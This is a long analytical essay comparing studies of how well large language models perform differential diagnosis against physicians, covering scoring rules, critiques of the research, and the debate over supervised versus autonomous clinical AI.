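Healthcare Innovation asked Succi what would have followed if the models had been very good at differential diagnosis. He replied that regulation and liability would still be unsolved. He compared medicine to flying, saying that planes can operate "essentially autonomously" but that he still wouldn't board one without a pilot.

The pilot comparison makes his case for supervision partly independent of his own study. If he would want a pilot on a plane that flies itself well, he would presumably want a physician supervising a model that scored 100%, and no future benchmark could change his mind. That is a defensible position about responsibility and rare emergencies, but the 80% failure rate doesn't support it, so it needs a separate argument. The comparison also assumes a supervisor as attentive as a pilot, who stays with one plane for the whole flight.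 A physician may instead approve a stack of drafted messages between appointments.

Succi expects the technology to "get there" in five to 20 years, and its use at scale to take decades. This forecast is hard to reconcile with his view that difficulty when information is scarce is "always going to be a limitation". Both can be true only if something other than today's kind of LLM gets there, or if a system can be good enough despite the limitation. His longer estimate must refer to use by medical institutions, since many patients already ask chatbots medical questions without waiting for regulators.

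At least one developer already requires supervision in its usage policy. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the policy classes medical diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses and requires a qualified professional to review any AI-assisted content or decision. A person asking Claude about chest pain at midnight has no such professional available, so the policy does little for the patients Succi worries about most.

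### Support from other physicians

Steven Novella, a neurologist at Yale, reached a similar conclusion, drawing on 30 years of teaching. He argued on Science-Based Medicine that written cases overstate the skill of whoever solves them, because teachers present them "tied in a bow". Someone has already filtered the information, included the critical facts, and perhaps unintentionally shaped the story because they know how it ends. He suspects that models would do far worse in a real clinic, where information is noisy and incomplete.

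If Novella is right, the Mass General Brigham scores are too high, and so are favourable results from tidy cases. His point applies less to the results from Brodeur's team, which used records of real emergency patients, although clinicians had written those records too. Novella presents his prediction as a suspicion, and confirming it would require a trial in a working clinic.

Novella also disagrees with Rao's team about what a supervised model should be used for. He thinks models have broad knowledge but poor judgement, while experienced clinicians are good at making sense of incomplete information. He would therefore let an expert use a model during differential diagnosis to suggest things the expert may have missed, whereas Rao's team would keep the model out of that stage.

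The team at Peter Attia MD argued that regulators don't approve drugs just because they look promising in early tests, and that clinics should hold AI to the same standard. It wants prospective data showing that a particular system reliably improves patients' outcomes in live clinical work. Until then, it would accept supervised use for lower-stakes tasks such as summaries and documentation. It added that a model that is right 90% of the time has no validated way to detect that it may be wrong in the other 10%.

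This argument is stronger than Succi's appeal to pattern prediction because it doesn't depend on a theory about architecture, and a good enough trial could answer it. The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because patients usually can't buy an unapproved drug but can open a chatbot at any time. Even if clinics followed the standard, patients at home would keep using chatbots as before.

The same standard applies to supervision. A model's weakness justifies adding a physician only if the physician catches more errors than they miss or introduce, and Rao and colleagues did not compare physicians with models. A physician who has examined the patient has an obvious advantage over a chatbot that has read a paragraph, but Attia's team cites a randomised trial in which access to an LLM did not meaningfully improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. To treat supervised AI like a drug, researchers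 would have to show that patients do better when a physician works with the model than when the same physician works without it.

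## The case that models already match physicians at diagnosis

Rao and colleagues had no physicians' scores to compare with the models'. On 30 April 2026, seventeen days after their paper came out, *Science* published a study that had them, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, and on most measures the model did better than the physicians. The senior researchers were Arjun Manrai (Harvard Medical School), Adam Rodman (Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston) and Jonathan Chen (Stanford). Three of their co-authors have posts at Massachusetts General or Brigham and Women's, the two hospitals that Succi's employer, Mass General Brigham, is named after.

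Brodeur and colleagues claimed "superhuman" performance in the study's 2024 preprint. They dropped that word from the journal version, where they conclude that LLMs have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". Rao's team also tested o1, so the two groups reached their different conclusions partly because they gave the same model different tasks.

### Real patients in an emergency department

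The last of the six experiments is the most persuasive because it gave the model and physicians the same records of real patients. According to the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues randomly chose 80 cases from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess, all of them patients who came to the emergency department and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of these cases.

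For each patient, the researchers extracted the hospital record at three points. At triage, a nurse had recorded the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, with a short note and a presumptive diagnosis. By the second point, an emergency physician had added a history, examination findings and their reasoning, and laboratory results and imaging reports were available. By the third, the admitting team had written its own assessment and plan.

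Two attending physicians (fully trained doctors who take final responsibility for patients) and two models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, read the text from each point and listed up to five possible diagnoses. The physicians did not meet the patients. Two other attending physicians, Rodman and Zahir Kanjee, had read each patient's whole record, including later visits, to determine the actual diagnosis. They then graded the lists without being told who or what had written them. A list counted as a success if it included the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

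| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two points but not at admission, where o1 beat the better physician by only two patients. They wrote that the gap was widest at triage, where the least information is available. The published rates don't quite support this. o1 succeeded with 11 more patients than the two physicians' average at triage, and with 11.5 more after the emergency physician's evaluation. The lead halved by admission. A safer claim is that o1 was ahead until the record was nearly complete.

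The comparison was fair in that everyone read the same text, but a text-only test suited the model, which can't examine a patient. The two physicians were internists, who don't normally see patients as they first arrive at an emergency department. From the second point on, the record also included the treating doctors' own opinions, so a reader could succeed partly by agreeing with them. This objection applies less to the triage result, although the nurse's presumptive diagnosis may have helped everyone.

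The blinding also seems to have been slightly imperfect. The graders tried to guess whether each list came from a person or a model. One said "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%, and Brodeur and colleagues judged the blinding successful. But the first grader named the source correctly 15.2% of the time. If that is a share of all the lists, almost all of that grader's guesses were right, and about one list in six looked recognisably human or artificial. Both graders also co-wrote the study. These problems are unlikely to explain a lead of nine to 13 patients at triage, but independent graders would have been better.

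In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Rodman said his main conclusion was that the model works with "the messy real-world data of the emergency department". Outside experts were impressed, with reservations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey called the paper excellent but objected to a press release that spoke of outperforming doctors in "emergency room decisions". The model had only given second opinions on paper. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the paper does not analyse where the model fails. The model missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 patients at triage, and readers can't tell whether those patients were, for example, mostly elderly or had unusual symptoms.

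Brodeur and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They note that emergency doctors often decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and that diagnostic accuracy is not always the goal. A doctor who can't yet name the cause of a patient's breathlessness may still correctly give oxygen and order a scan.

### Five experiments on written cases

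The other experiments used vignettes and an early version of the model called o1-preview. The physicians' scores came from earlier studies.

| Cases | Measure | o1-preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 published case conferences | Correct diagnosis somewhere in the list | 78.3% | Lower, on a subset of 101 cases |
| 20 training cases | Perfect score for written reasoning | 78 of 80 answers | 28 of 80 |
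| 5 management cases | Median score | 89% | 34% |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | Median score | 97% | 74% |
| 5 primary care cases | Estimates of how likely a disease is | Close to GPT-4's | More variable |

The case conferences come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which has long published difficult cases for doctors to diagnose. The model's first suggestion was correct in 52% of them. When Brodeur and colleagues asked which test to order next, they judged its answer exactly right in 87.5% of cases and unhelpful in only 1.5%. The diagnostic task was harder in one respect than the one Rao's team set, because the model had to generate the possible conditions itself instead of sorting a list.

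Because the journal's cases are public, the model may have seen some of them in training. The team checked for this by comparing its results on cases published before and after its training data ended. The model found the diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Memory may have helped a little, but it can't explain most of the score.

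The abstract overstates the results when it says that the model outperformed physicians in all the experiments. On the six diagnostic cases, which researchers have kept unpublished so that nobody can memorise the answers, the model's estimated lead over physicians was 20 points. With so few cases, the plausible range ran from just below zero to 41 points. In the training cases, the team also counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor must consider even if they are unlikely, appeared in the first list. This may be the study's most important measure for patients. The model typically included 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly more than the physicians did.

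### Li's objections to the management cases

The management cases produced the widest gap and the most quoted numbers. Each case had several questions about what to do next for a patient, and graders scored the answers against checklists that 25 experts had helped develop. The model's median score was 89%. Physicians using ordinary reference sources had scored 34%, physicians with access to GPT-4 41%, and GPT-4 alone 42%.

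Allen Li, a physician, objected in a letter on the *Science* website, which he reprinted as *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. His main complaint is that the checklists favour long answers. One question, on how to investigate a patient's unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points over 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. Graders deduct no points for needless or wrong tests. A doctor who starts with six sensible steps, worth a point each, and waits for the results would score about 32%, while a model that lists everything could come close to full marks.

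Li found a similar problem in the test plans for the journal's case conferences. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, the model suggested more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy and four specialist consultations, and the graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark. Succi worries that a poor differential leads to many unnecessary tests, and a scoring system that never deducts points for them can't detect that harm.

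An LLM's wordiness can't fully explain the 89%, because GPT-4 is also wordy and scored only 42% on the same management cases. The higher score might also reflect better reasoning, still longer answers or different graders. Li raises the grading problem too, since the physicians' scores came from a study published in 2025 and the team didn't regrade those answers alongside the model's. But he goes too far when he says in his summary that the earlier physicians had worked on different cases, because in this experiment they had answered the same five.

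He also argues that the model's advantage shrinks wherever a test calls for focused judgement, but his two examples, the cannot-miss diagnoses and the six unpublished cases, don't support this well. A longer list is more likely to include the cannot-miss diagnoses, so if the model gained mainly by listing more, it should have done especially well there. On the six unpublished cases, the model's lead was large but uncertain.

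Li accepts that the emergency department experiment is well designed. He says o1 put the correct diagnosis at the top of its list 67.1% of the time, but the team counted a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list. The model and the physicians were all limited to five diagnoses, so the model couldn't gain an advantage by listing more. Li concludes that o1 was somewhat better than two physicians when information was sparse and about equal to them by admission, which is close to what the results support. The 89% and 34% figures are much weaker evidence about what would happen to patients.

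### Whether doctors are still better at choosing treatment

A popular compromise is that AI has caught up with doctors at diagnosis, but doctors are still better at choosing treatment. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), which a Florida television station reprinted in August 2026, presents this as a finding in its headline. The article is Andrew Parsons's essay *Dr. ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*. Parsons, a University of Virginia physician who studies how doctors make such decisions, cites no experiment in which doctors did better than a model at choosing treatment.

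Parsons gives the example of two men of 68 who have the same slow-growing prostate cancer and must choose between treating it now and monitoring it. He cites a study of more than 82,000 men in which fewer than three in 100 died of the disease within 15 years whichever they chose, though the cancer was about twice as likely to spread in those who waited. One man is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer alone, so he has treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, which threatens him more than the tumour does, so his doctor recommends monitoring. Parsons writes that a model could give both men the statistics, but it has no information about what each man has been through or which risks he would accept.

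The example shows why two patients with the same diagnosis may need different plans, but not that a model would fail to produce them. Either man could tell a chatbot about his heart or his fears, and many patients see doctors who have never met them. Parsons makes a stronger point when he writes that such decisions require honest communication and shared decision-making.

Existing direct comparisons mostly favour the models. Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, tested AMIE, a medical chatbot built by Google, on consultations with actors playing patients over several visits. They found its management plans at least as good as those of primary care physicians. According to a table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, 95% of AMIE's plans for the first visit were appropriate overall,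 against 72% of the physicians'. The physicians had to work through an unfamiliar text chat, which probably hurt their performance. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports plans of similar overall quality from AMIE and physicians in a working clinic. Liévin and colleagues add that, compared with people, LLMs have generally done worse at management than at diagnosis, which gives limited support to the claim that models match physicians at diagnosis.

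### What the *Science* team wants

Brodeur and colleagues asked for prospective trials and for systems to monitor safety and cost as well as accuracy. They suggested that wider use of the tools might reduce harm from misdiagnosis, delay and lack of access to care, but did not propose that a model treat patients without a physician.

In October 2026 Rodman and Parsons published a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which UVA Research News summarised in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and health records, and they expect it to take on more of that work. But they argue that choosing a plan means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and that departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine for which "someone must answer". A clinician who is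 accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

This is a better argument than the August headline because it doesn't depend on doctors scoring higher. It resembles Succi's remark that he wouldn't board a plane without a pilot, however well the plane flew itself. It also sets a condition that many clinics would struggle to meet. Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician's responsibility is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision, so a doctor who approves a model's plan without reading it would not meet the condition.

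Although their results differ, Rodman and Succi both want a physician to remain responsible. Rodman would test models on diagnosis with real patients, while Rao and colleagues would limit them to tasks with little uncertainty.

### The argument that AI should work alone

Others want AI to practise without a doctor reviewing each case. The boldest recent argument for this is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 JAMA essay by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues. Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former White House health adviser. He and his co-authors argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting information from patients, drawing up a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect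 the gap to grow because the models are improving, while doctors who rely on them may lose skill.

Their evidence goes well beyond the *Science* study. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several of the comparisons they cite:

- In 159 simulated consultations, physicians who judged the results rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, and rated human doctors favourably 50% of the time.
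- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Internists managed 15.9% on a subset of 302.
- A Microsoft system that chooses tests within a budget solved difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, at lower cost.
- Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days with standard care.

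The first three comparisons put doctors in artificial conditions. In the Microsoft test, for instance, they could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which doctors would normally use for a baffling case. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported in October that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, which is still a large lead. The insulin trial involved real patients, but adjusting one drug towards a measurable target is a much narrower job than working out why someone is ill.

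One experiment in the *Nature Medicine* table comes closer to a doctor's work, because the AI had to request the information it used. Ferber and colleagues placed a system built on OpenAI models in a simulated hospital record and compared it with ten physicians on 311 emergency cases. The AI correctly diagnosed 87.8% of the cases and the physicians 78.1%. The AI also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the physicians. The cases covered only eight diagnoses, and the simulated patients' answers came from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know what was wrong.

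Emanuel conceded to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical situations. He said the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment discourages more. The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Southwick also quotes, said that the claim of superiority "remains unproven" because so few such studies exist. Two of the essay's four authors have money at stake. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. That is a reason to check their choice of studies, though it doesn't make the studies wrong.

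The essay's most provocative argument is that a sufficiently accurate AI could work autonomously. If AI is right 99.9% of the time, Emanuel told Southwick, doctors who correct it can introduce errors. Such a model would make one mistake in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who caught it but spoiled two correct answers would leave patients worse off than no reviewer at all. The logic is sound, but no model in these studies was close to 99.9%. At o1's triage accuracy, about 330 of every 1,000 lists would omit the diagnosis, and a reviewer would have to be quite careless to do more harm than good. The argument therefore applies first to narrow tasks on which a model hardly ever errs. Emanuel and his co-authors predict only that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030, and they call the prospect "unsettling" in the closing sentence that Epocrates quotes.

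Many physicians reacted to the essay with anger and disbelief, but the oncologist Vinay Prasad called its central claim "absolutely possible". In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws an objection from medicine's long effort to improve quality, in which hospitals measure both what clinicians do and how patients fare. All five tasks in the essay are things clinicians do. A model could excel at each, and patients might still fare no better if they can't get the scan it recommends or don't take the drug.

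### Patients who have no doctor

A second argument for autonomy is that AI could help patients who can't see a physician, even if it is no better than one. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published the day before the *Science* study, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) argue that the shortage of clinicians in the United States creates urgent demand for AI that makes decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Robert Wachter's support is telling because the August essay singles him out as an opponent on accuracy. He has written that the best care will come from physicians aided by AI, with AI alone as medicine's "economy class". Someone can hold that view and still think AI alone is better than no care.

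Alon Bergman, a health economist at the University of Pennsylvania, set out the reasoning in an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. AI that helps existing clinicians see more patients can't make up a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians limits the gain and the extra patients may burn them out. Only AI that provides some care with little or no supervision adds capacity, he argued. He gave the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. A patient who now waits weeks or drives for hours could have an online visit with an AI that takes a full history, handles routine problems and passes anything serious to a human.

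The Mass General Brigham position faces a real difficulty, because if every answer needs a physician's review, the places with the fewest physicians benefit least. The Cicero Institute, a US think tank, makes the point more bluntly in *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. It describes shortages and waiting times as "present harms, not hypothetical ones" and argues that people will use AI for medical problems anyway, inside the health system or outside it. The bill would create licences for AI that diagnoses and prescribes without human involvement in individual cases, even for critical conditions.

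Bergman is more cautious. In his example, the AI would first have to pass the exams doctors take, then work in the clinic for a period while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar and Stern also consider licensing AI like a practitioner, but they think letting it practise independently "may still be a stretch".

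The *Science* study supports the access argument less than it may seem to. At triage, o1 read notes from a trained nurse who had seen the patient and measured their vital signs. A clinic that still has a nurse could supply something similar, but a person alone at home usually can't. The study also didn't compare o1 with the care such patients now receive, which may be a long wait or nothing. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want to go to the emergency room and be treated by an LLM. Most people would presumably prefer the doctor, but Bergman is asking about a town where the choice is between the LLM and a drive of several hours.

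## Can models reason from little information?

Rao and colleagues found that models were weakest at the start of a case, when there is little information about the patient. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1's lead over physicians was larger early in an emergency visit than at admission. Both findings can be true if physicians lose even more accuracy than models when information is limited.

In the emergency experiment, o1's success rate was 14.5 percentage points lower at triage than at admission, while the two physicians' rates were 23.6 and 19.7 points lower. Both teams found that models do worse with less information, but they disagree about how doctors compare. Rao and colleagues wrote that clinicians "preserve uncertainty and iteratively refine differential diagnoses" where models do not. In the emergency experiment, however, having less information lowered the physicians' success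 rates more than o1's.

The size of the gap between the two sets of scores is harder to explain. According to Mass General Brigham, every model, including o1, failed more than 80% of the differential questions. Yet o1 found the diagnosis for two thirds of the emergency patients at triage, with less information than the MSD Manual's cases supply. Scarce information alone can't explain the low score, so the gap is probably due to how the two teams designed their tests.

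| | Rao and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues (emergency experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 29 published teaching cases | 76 real patients, all admitted to hospital |
| Earliest information | History and physical examination | Triage nurse's note and vital signs |
| Task | Pick every condition that can't yet be ruled out | Write down up to five possible diagnoses |
| What counts as right | Every choice matches the answer key | The eventual diagnosis, or one very close to it, is on the list |
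| Human comparison | None | Two internists |
| Reasoning | Optional settings off | Effort set to high |

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Under the strict rule, a model must judge every condition in a question correctly. Suppose a question lists eight conditions and the model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all eight right is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so it would fail about 83% of such questions. At 95% accuracy per condition, it would still fail about 34%.

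| Judgements correct | Failure rate, 6 conditions | 8 conditions | 10 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82% | 90% | 94% |
| 80% | 74% | 83% | 89% |
| 90% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| 95% | 26% | 34% | 40% |

The longer the list, the harder it is to get entirely right. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested three models on cases from the same manual. They explained their scoring with an example question that listed ten conditions, six of them correct. A model that was right about nine conditions in ten would still fail most questions of that length, because it would get at least one condition wrong.

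The published results fit this arithmetic. Peter Attia MD put the models' partial-credit accuracy on the differential diagnosis at about 75%, which would produce a failure rate above 80% on any list of six or more conditions. The 80% figure is therefore roughly what 75% accuracy would produce under a strict scoring rule, not evidence of a further weakness. If the lists had eight conditions, a typical failed answer would have had two or three wrong.

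Real judgements are not independent. If a model's errors cluster in a few hard cases, it will get more questions fully right than the table predicts, but it can also get fewer. *SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used intensive-care records to pair a patient who had a given disease with a similar patient who didn't, so a model that gave both the same answer would be wrong about one of them. GPT-4o was right about 68% of individual patients. If its errors had been independent, it would have been right about both patients in 46% of the pairs, but it was right about both in only 37%.

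The strict rule is also harder to satisfy on a differential than on a final diagnosis. A final-diagnosis question usually has one right answer, so a model that picks it 90% of the time fails 10% of the questions. A model that is equally reliable on each of eight conditions in a differential fails 57%. Part of the gap in the strict figures therefore comes from the number of judgements each question requires. The gap of about 20 points under partial credit avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that the differential is harder for models.

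### A more forgiving rule

Brodeur and colleagues gave full credit if the correct diagnosis, or something very close to it, appeared anywhere on the list. Suppose a breathless patient turns out to have heart failure, and a model lists heart failure, asthma, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. That list would get full credit under this rule, but it would fail under the strict rule if the MSD answer key also included bronchitis. A list of heart failure and four absurd suggestions would satisfy the emergency department's graders but not the medical students who marked the MSD cases.

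The choice of rule can greatly change a score. On the published case conferences, the same o1-preview answers score 52% if only the first suggestion counts and 78.3% if the whole list does. Epocrates reports that the figure reached 97.9% once near misses counted. The forgiving rule helps explain why o1's score in the emergency department looks so much better than any in the MSD study. It can't explain o1's lead over the physicians there, since they were scored by it too.

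Neither rule is a good measure of a differential. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) argues that graders should judge a list on the information available at the time, not on the diagnosis doctors later confirm. On that view, Brodeur's rule is unfair to a doctor who sensibly lists five common causes for a patient who turns out to have a rare one. The MSD key does fit what is known when the question is asked, but the strict rule allows no acceptable alternatives and penalises a harmless extra condition as heavily as a missed emergency. The proposed rubric would give its lowest mark for missing a critical diagnosis that the evidence already supported.

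A score that gave more weight to dangerous omissions might not favour the models. In Brodeur's training cases, o1-preview listed the diagnoses a doctor must not miss about as well as physicians did. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) describe worse results in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In five deliberately difficult scenarios, models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those that experts considered essential for safety.

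### What the models had to do

One of the manual's cases, Merck Manuals' *Dyspnea and Back Pain in a 24-yr-old Man*, shows how it words a differential question. It asks which "of the following differential diagnoses cannot be excluded" on the history and physical examination, and allows more than one answer. (Merck is the manual's name in the United States.)

That question makes no sense without a list of options, so Rao's models almost certainly saw one, as the models in Chai and Zomorrodi's test did. Rao's remark in the press release that models struggle at the "open-ended start of a case" therefore describes the problem a doctor faces better than the one her team gave the models.

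In Brodeur's emergency experiment, o1 had to come up with its own diagnoses, so the better result came from the more open-ended task. This is evidence against the idea that models fail because they can't produce possible diagnoses from sparse notes, though the lenient scoring makes it impossible to say how strong that evidence is.

The phrase "cannot be excluded" also sets a low threshold, because a condition can be quite unlikely and still be impossible to rule out without a test. A model that picked only the conditions it rated as reasonably likely would leave out some that the key includes, and a doctor might do the same. Some of the failures may be disagreements about how likely a condition must be to be included.

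The MSD cases should have been easier for the models in at least one respect. They are public, so the models may have been trained on them, whereas o1 had presumably not been trained on the hospital's private records. But Brodeur's sample left out everyone the emergency department sent home. Admitted patients are sicker and more likely to have a disease that later tests confirm, so the experiment can't show how o1 would do with someone whose chest pain never gets a clear explanation.

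### Closing early or disagreeing with the key

Chai and Zomorrodi's scores offer some evidence on whether models "collapse prematurely" onto one answer, which the scores from Rao's team can't show. Chai and Zomorrodi measured the share of correct conditions each model picked and, judging by their examples, didn't deduct points for extra picks. GPT-4o picked 71.0% of the correct conditions, Llama 3.3 70B 71.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 61.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were also among the 21 models in the 2026 study.

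If an answer key had five or six correct conditions, a model that collapsed onto a single answer would score at most 20%. These models missed about three or four of every ten conditions, which is a real fault but not a "collapse". Jiang and colleagues nevertheless cite premature closure as a finding by Rao's team, when it was the team's interpretation.

Chai and Zomorrodi also found a different ranking of the stages. The models did worst at choosing tests. The best model picked only 50.8% of the correct options, even though the researchers had already given it the correct differential diagnosis. The ranking of the early stages evidently depends on how researchers score them.

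All three of Chai and Zomorrodi's models named the final diagnosis at least 96.8% of the time, while Rao's weakest models managed about 60% on a similarly strict measure. One possible reason is that Chai and Zomorrodi gave their models the correct answers to the earlier questions, while Rao's models reached the final question with their own mistakes still in the conversation. If so, the gap would be some of the best evidence that a poor differential does harm later in a case. It is only a hint, though, because the studies also differed in other ways, including the models and the exact set of cases.

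The Script Concordance Test, which medical schools use to assess judgement under uncertainty, provides better evidence that models overcommit. Test-takers read a possible diagnosis and then a new finding, and rate how much more or less likely the finding makes that diagnosis, from −2 to +2. Graders compare these ratings with those of an expert panel. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 such questions and compared them with students, residents and attending physicians. The models chose the extreme ratings too often and the neutral one too rarely. Even reasoning models scored much lower on this test than they do on ordinary multiple-choice exams.

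This supports Succi's concern more directly than his own team's data do. A doctor who overreacts to each new finding will drop some conditions too soon and pursue others for too long. But people also misjudge probabilities. In Brodeur's primary care cases, 553 clinicians and two models estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test. Li points out that all the groups overestimated the likelihood of uncommon conditions.

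*SUP-MIMIC* shows the opposite tendency, towards rejecting a diagnosis. The models received measurements from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and had to decide whether the patient had a particular disease. They were 30 to 50 percentage points better at recognising the absence of a disease than its presence. When patients with the same disease looked very different, the models often recognised the typical patient and missed the unusual one. The effect may be weaker in a leading chatbot that reads ordinary notes, because tables of numbers are an awkward format for a language model and several of the models tested were small.

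### What doctors would have scored

Rao and colleagues did not test physicians on the MSD questions, and they reply that they never set out to compare models with clinicians. That is a fair defence of the scores, but they do compare the two when they contrast models that settle on an answer early with clinicians who keep an open mind.

Doctors would probably fail a lot of these questions too. On questions with eight conditions, a doctor would have to agree with the answer key on more than 97% of the conditions to get four out of five questions fully right, again assuming independent judgements. A doctor who agreed with the key on 90% would fail more than half the questions. Doctors might still do much better than the models, which would be easy to test because the manual publishes these cases for doctors and students to work through.

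The *Science* study compared the model with only two internists at one hospital in its emergency experiment, the part relevant to reasoning from little information. With two different physicians, the model's lead at triage might have been half or twice as large. Manrai told Michigan Public that the model had outperformed "our very large physician baseline", but that baseline included hundreds of clinicians only across the written cases.

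Models looked less capable in a much larger study of real patients, though the task was different. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared the decisions of seven models with those of 25 emergency physicians for 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The task was to assign each patient one of five levels of urgency. The best models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same level as the physicians for 61.7% of patients, and GPT-5 Instant did poorly on every measure.

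Here the physicians' decisions served as the answer key, so no model could have beaten the doctors. Any disagreement counted against the model, even if the physician had misjudged the patient. Brodeur and colleagues avoided this by checking everyone's lists against what later turned out to be wrong with the patient. Their method has the drawback of hindsight, but it allows either the model or the physicians to score higher.

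### Reasoning settings and the age of the models

Li notes that Brodeur and colleagues set the model's reasoning effort to high and its output limit to the maximum. Rao's models ran with optional reasoning settings off, so they may have had less room to work through a case before answering.

This can't account for much of the difference in o1's results, because o1 reasons before it answers whether or not the user asks it to. It could matter more for models such as Claude 4.5 Opus, where the user can turn extended reasoning on. In the team's regression, reasoning models were about four percentage points more accurate per question. A gain from 80% to 84% per condition would be useful, but it would only cut the failure rate on an eight-condition question from 83% to 75%.

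Chai and Zomorrodi tried to make older models reason by including worked examples with step-by-step explanations in their instructions. On differential diagnosis, GPT-4o's score fell from 68.6% to between 57% and 59%, depending on how they chose the examples. One version of the method cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 62.3% to 47.6%, while Llama's rose slightly at best. The researchers suspect that the imposed steps interfered with methods the models had already learned. They had only about 25 cases for this comparison, and the result is weak evidence about models that developers have trained to reason.

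All of these models are now old. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, so by December 2026 it had been out for two years. Among the leading models in Rao's study, GPT-4.5 dates from February 2025, Grok 4 from July and GPT-5 from August, and the newest models in the study are about a year old. Newer models generally beat older ones in that study, so its scores and o1's emergency department results probably understate the performance a patient would get from a leading chatbot today.

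The most informative next step would be to give the same 29 cases to current models with reasoning turned on and to a group of physicians, then report which conditions each missed or added. This could settle most of the disagreement about how to interpret the 80% figure without a clinical trial.

### When models have to ask for information

Both teams gave the models the facts of each case, so the models didn't have to gather any themselves. A patient who types "I'm short of breath" into a chatbot has given it almost no information, so a good answer depends on the model asking the right questions.

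Braitsch and colleagues tested this skill in July 2026 with their blood cancer cases. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 40.2%. The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. That left genetic test results unread in the last round, when they mattered most for treatment.

Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because a model with more medical knowledge will also be better at choosing what to request. The test's format may also have discouraged requests. About 17% of requests were invalid, another 15% were for results not yet available,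 and the test ended a case early after too many wrong requests.

The round-by-round results don't show that models do worst with the least information. Models gave a fully correct diagnosis 48.7% of the time in the first round and 41.6% in the last, a fall that partly reflects the last round's stricter standard. Completely wrong diagnoses also fell, from 17.0% to 11.6%. In one case, most models correctly identified that an early bone marrow disorder had become acute leukaemia, but lost marks because they didn't give the full classification.

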